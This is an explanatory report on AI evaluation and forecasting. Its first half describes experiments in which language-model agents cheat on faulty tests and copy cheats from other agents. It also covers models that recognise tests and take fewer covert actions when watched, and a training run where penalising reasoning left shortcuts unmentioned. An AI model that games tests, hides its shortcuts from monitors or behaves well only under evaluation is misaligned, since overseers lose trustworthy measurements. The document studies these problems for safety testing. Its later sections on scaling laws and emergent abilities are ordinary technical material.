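The share of agents that cheated was higher among those that had seen one accepted cheat than among those that had seen none: 86% against 9% for gpt-4.1, and 58% against 17% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Such figures can go out of date quickly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

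Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall share of cheaters after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. Cheating did not always persist, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

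Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results therefore show how readily cheating spreads after it starts, but not how often it starts in ordinary work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating that started without planting, when one agent in a team working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the grader. The system stored every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent proofs while looking for useful techniques.

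In real incidents, it is harder to tell whether other agents influenced an agent to cheat or it was already inclined to. Some OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem when they randomly assign which agents see a cheat.

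### Why the rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose that three agents work in turn, and that each cheats 7% of the time when it works alone. If their failures were independent, all three would cheat in 0.07³, or about 0.03%, of cases. But suppose that each later agent cheats 94% of the time after an accepted cheat and 4% of the time after honest work. The probability that all three cheat is then

0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.062

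or 6.2%, about 180 times as high. The probability that at least one cheats goes the other way, from 20% to 14%, because agents that see only honest work cheat less than agents working alone. Multiplying the single-agent rates therefore overstates how often something goes wrong and greatly understates how often everything goes wrong together. The second error is more dangerous if the other agents are there to catch mistakes.

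Agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Using different models may make their failures less alike, but the failures are still linked if all the agents read the same record. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents violated their permissions more often as tasks passed down longer chains of delegation, even where they completed more of the tasks. A tester has to run the whole team, count how often its members fail together, and repeat the test if the team's size, record or instructions change. Vaid recommends that tests of a single model also show it other agents' graded work.

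### How testers measure evaluation awareness

Unlike a steel specimen, which has the same strength whether or not it is in a testing machine, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

The most direct way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to show it some conversations and ask which are tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that, given a test and a real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. OpenAI used a similar question to check its deployment simulation, and GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both the simulated and the real conversations as tests. This method measures whether a model can identify tests when asked, which it may never do unprompted.

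Testers can instead count how often a model mentions a test without being asked. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found such remarks in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor. OpenAI reports an increase, across alignment tests, capability tests and games, in what it calls metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about how graders or overseers will respond. OpenAI says that metagaming does no harm in itself, but that it may not stay visible in what a model writes. A count of written remarks can therefore miss awareness. It did so for Claude Opus 4.6, where a tool that translates activations into text revealed suspicions of being tested that the model had not written down.

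### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter the model's awareness and leave the task unchanged. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from users. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. The models took fewer covert actions when the researchers made their written reasoning show more of this awareness, and more when they made it show less. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

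Anthropic researchers similarly suppressed activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests.

When a model recognises tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour can be much lower than the rate in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the tester will measure a rate of 1%. In real use, where it suspects a test only 5% of the time, the rate will be 4.75%. If it recognises every test, the tester will measure a rate of zero, however many tests are run.

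A tester can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by comparing runs with and without signs of awareness. This comparison can mislead because the tests a model recognises may also be the ones with the most obvious incentives to misbehave. Schoen and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the awareness directly, but a model with edited reasoning or suppressed activations may also differ from the original in other ways.

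### The Gemini training run

Many of these methods depend on models writing down what they are thinking, and training can weaken that evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as to its answers.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full report. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, but features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

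Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently, and the total rose by the same 26%. It would take 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. The penalty would have turned some evident failures into hidden ones, so a tester who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though silent shortcuts had quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed about the same. The penalty therefore probably caused the change. But it was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages may not apply to others.

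### What testers do about it

Google gives this case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who follows that rule can still penalise shortcuts in the model's answers or actions, but even then the reasoning may not stay informative.

Testers can reduce evaluation awareness by building tests from real conversations and working environments, so that a model suspects a test about as often as it does in real use. They can also report how often the model suspected a test alongside their results, and look for signs that it is deliberately doing badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

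Testers who rely on a model's written reasoning also need to know how well the model can control what it writes in that reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

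## Predicting the failures of a network before it is tested

Every method described so far needs a finished network that someone can run or take apart. Developers would rather predict what a network will get wrong before they build it, from its planned size and training data. If they can't, they could still use a few standard measurements to predict its failures, as a bridge designer uses the published yield strength of Grade 50 steel. Developers can already predict some averages this way, but they can rarely predict which particular inputs a network will fail on.

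### The scaling law for loss

Developers predict pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, better than any other average. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and the loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.07.

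In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues predicted a language model's loss with the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a network with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the last two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. A network with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens takes about as much computation to train, but its terms are 0.05 and 0.25, so its predicted loss is 1.99. DeepMind already had a network of the larger size, Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller one, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range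 of tests. Bartoldson and colleagues later used a formula of the same form for image networks under attack.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the paper's charts and found that these constants fitted the data poorly. Their own constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, only slightly different from the loss the original constants give. But their estimate of E, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training data, differs more, at 1.82. Forecasts far outside the measured range are therefore much less certain than forecasts near it.

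OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's final loss on internal code by extrapolating only from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. The company made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and it was very accurate. It depended on training the small models with the same methods as GPT-4.

### What an average leaves out

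Suppose one network has a loss of 0.80 on every token, and another has a loss of 0.79 on 999 tokens in 1,000 and 10.79 on the remaining one. Both average 0.80, so the scaling law predicts the same figure for both. But on that one token, the second network gives the right answer a probability of about 1 in 49,000. If the token is the dose in a prescription, the network will almost always write the wrong dose.

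Rare failures hardly affect a network's average loss. If the loss rises from 1 to 11 on one token in a million, the average rises by 0.00001, and published losses typically have only two or three decimal places. A developer could therefore predict the average loss accurately and still miss rare but important failures.

### The break in OpenAI's record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained), going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

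Writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the loss record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ratio is between four and ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

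Extending the old line from February to November would have overestimated the loss by about 0.10. That error is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose losses were about 0.99 and 0.91 according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

The scaling law relates loss to size and data, not to dates, so this doesn't refute it. But if methods stay fixed and training runs grow by the same factor each year, loss should fall more slowly over time. For example, if the part of the loss above E starts at 0.50 and shrinks by a fifth each year, it falls by 0.10 in the first year and 0.08 in the second. A sudden acceleration therefore requires a jump in computation, better methods or both.

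In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check how much scaling up pretraining and the accumulated research each contributed, because the published chart shows dates and not the computation used. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis.

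Training methods can change enough to make an old formula for predicting performance useless. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public training recipe and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved performance as much as using 12.0 times as much computation, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, a model trained with 2025 data and recipes would perform as well as a formula fitted in 2019 predicts for a model trained with 44 times as much computation. Patel and Han measured performance on fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different training data are hard to compare.

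Small experiments can mislead a developer about how well a new method will work at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) notes that many improvements help little or even hurt in small training runs, and that their benefit grows with computation. A developer who tests such a method only at small scale might reject it, or fit a formula that underestimates the large model's performance.

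Part of the break may come from the measurement. Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI has changed how it divides text into tokens. If a text takes 250 tokens under the old scheme and 230 under the new one, a model that predicts the whole text equally well has a 9% higher loss per token under the new scheme. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the chart may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Without the correction, the early decline would look too slow and the later acceleration too large. The test set is also small. Mowshowitz still doubts that the break is an artefact, and Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

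### When loss and ability part company

After pretraining, developers train a model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems or for giving answers that people prefer. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Mowshowitz notes that even GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss.

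Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much ability rises when loss stays the same. Ivanov measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal loss, the score rose about half as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%) as it did for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading commercial models.

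The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss showed a break but, according to Techkoll, neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching one. METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise for reasons unrelated to loss. Measures of ability can also show different trends from one another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on a fourth, which allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

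### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Even if loss falls smoothly, individual abilities may not improve smoothly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which language models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. They called these abilities emergent, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

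In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring had produced most of the jumps. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, so it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.95, p¹⁰ rises from 0.1% to 11% and then 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score on a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer stays near zero and then jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two ways of scoring, one of which required an exact match.

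Few researchers now treat a sudden rise in a score as proof of a sudden change inside the network, but the rise can still be hard to predict. Suppose a user needs all ten digits of an answer to be correct. If the network gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. A small error in forecasting p then produces a large error in the forecast score, since a p of 0.90 gives 35% and a p of 0.95 gives 60%.

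OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Other trends reversed. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible from its odds, not its outcome. Several earlier models did worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well.

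In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published attempts to predict task performance from loss and found that performance closely followed a simple law in only 39% of cases. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss chart. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A tester would need to know which abilities these will be in order to prepare for them.

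### Predicting success task by task

Another approach gives up on predicting from size and data alone. It tests the finished model once on a standard set of tasks and then predicts its results on others. Lexin Zhou and colleagues developed the most detailed version in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025):

1. They wrote 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or attention to details in a long text. Level 0 means no demand, and level 5 or above means a very high one.
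2. A language model, GPT-4o, used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.
3. They ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, much like METR's time horizon.
4. For each model, they trained a random forest to predict from all of a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly.

A simplified version with a single scale shows how this works. Suppose that the probability of success is

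P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(a − d)))

where a is the model's ability and d is the task's demand. A model with an ability of 3.5 has an 88% chance on a task with a demand of 2.5 and a 12% chance on one with a demand of 4.5. Nobody has to run the model on the new task, and the ratings give a reason for the forecast, such as that the task needs more knowledge of chemistry than the model has.

Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reports that the method's predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, across both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The method did better than predictors that used embeddings or a specially trained language model, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training data.

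How useful 88% accuracy is depends on how often the model fails. If it fails on 200 of 1,000 tasks, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time without predicting a single failure. If the 120 errors of an 88% accurate forecast are half missed failures and half false alarms, the forecast predicts 140 of the 200 failures. That would help a company decide which work to give the model. But if the model fails on one task in 10,000, a forecast with 60 false alarms per 1,000 tasks would be of little use, because it would raise about 600 false alarms for every real failure.

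The method also predicts only whether a model can do a task, not whether it will cheat or give harmful help. Angell and colleagues found that merely rewording a request can make a harmful reply far more likely. Both wordings ask for much the same thing, so ratings of their demands would probably be almost equal.

### Whether a theory of deep learning is possible

All these formulas came from fitting curves to results. A theory would derive them from how training works, and would ideally show where they stop holding. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging.

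Proponents' best argument for a predictive theory of neural networks is that researchers can read the exact rule by which training changes each weight, record every value and repeat the experiment at will. Physicists, by contrast, have to infer the laws of motion from observations. Networks are complex, but physics has found simple laws for complex systems before. The pressure of a gas, for example, follows a simple law although nobody tracks its molecules. Scaling laws are one example of such simplicity in networks.

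Another of their examples, the edge of stability, concerns training. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the curvature of the valley. With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, the factor is −0.5, so the distance halves. With a curvature of 250, the factor is −1.5, so the distance grows. Steps move closer to the bottom only when the curvature is below 2/η, which is 200 here. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when networks train on all their data at every step, the curvature typically rises to about this limit and stays close to it. A developer can therefore roughly predict the curvature from the step size, even for a network with millions of weights.

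Simon and colleagues openly prefer accurate predictions of averages to guarantees about the worst case. They list foundations for safety work as a goal, but admit that theory still plays little part in everyday practice. Predicting a failure on one input in a million is more like predicting the path of a single molecule than the pressure of a gas. A theory of averages could still help with rare failures. Jones and colleagues extrapolated the scores of the worst queries by assuming that they follow a particular curve. If a theory explained why the scores follow that curve and when they would stop doing so, testers could use it to judge which forecasts to trust, even if it couldn't identify individual bad queries.

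Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that deep learning has regularities but finds that most hold only in closely related settings, whereas gravity explains both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit. Nguyen makes exceptions for scaling laws and for theories of extremely wide networks, which predict how settings such as step size should change as a network grows. The evidence from testing mostly supports this view. Accuracy on the line needs new constants for each shift, and the constant hazard proposed for agents did not fit later data. Even Nguyen's two exceptions predict averages or training settings, not which inputs will fail.

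Worden (2026) makes the most pessimistic case, in *AI and World Models*. Worden argues that engineers test a device to confirm a theory of it, and that this theory covers the cases they didn't test. Worden imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each product in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if it gets 120 products right, it may get the next one wrong, because the only theory of the program is the table itself. A large network is similar because a full account of it would be a list of billions of weights, and predicting an output from that list amounts to running the network.

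This argument is strong for the worst case but goes too far when applied to average performance. If the program correctly multiplies enough randomly drawn pairs of numbers, a tester can bound its error rate without any theory of the table, as with the steel specimens. But the bound does not apply to any particular untested pair, or to users who multiply a different mix of numbers.

Worden also holds that nobody can prove a general property of a large network across a set of inputs. Randomised smoothing is a partial counterexample, although its guarantees cover only small changes to an input and apply to the noisy procedure built around the network. Worden similarly proposes building the network into a larger system, with an outer part that engineers understand and can use to veto any output. For physical robots, the outer part might simulate the effects of an action before allowing it. Worden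 thinks it would also have to model people and societies, which is much harder than checking the temperature in a reactor.

Like a network, a steel plate fails at its worst flaw rather than its average one. Engineers therefore estimate the longest crack an inspection might miss and use fracture mechanics to check that the plate would survive it. Researchers have no quantity comparable to crack length for networks. Distance from the training data is an inadequate substitute because, as Nguyen notes, nobody has a generally reliable way to decide when an input lies outside the training distribution, and because adversarial examples show that a network can fail on an image almost identical to one it gets right.
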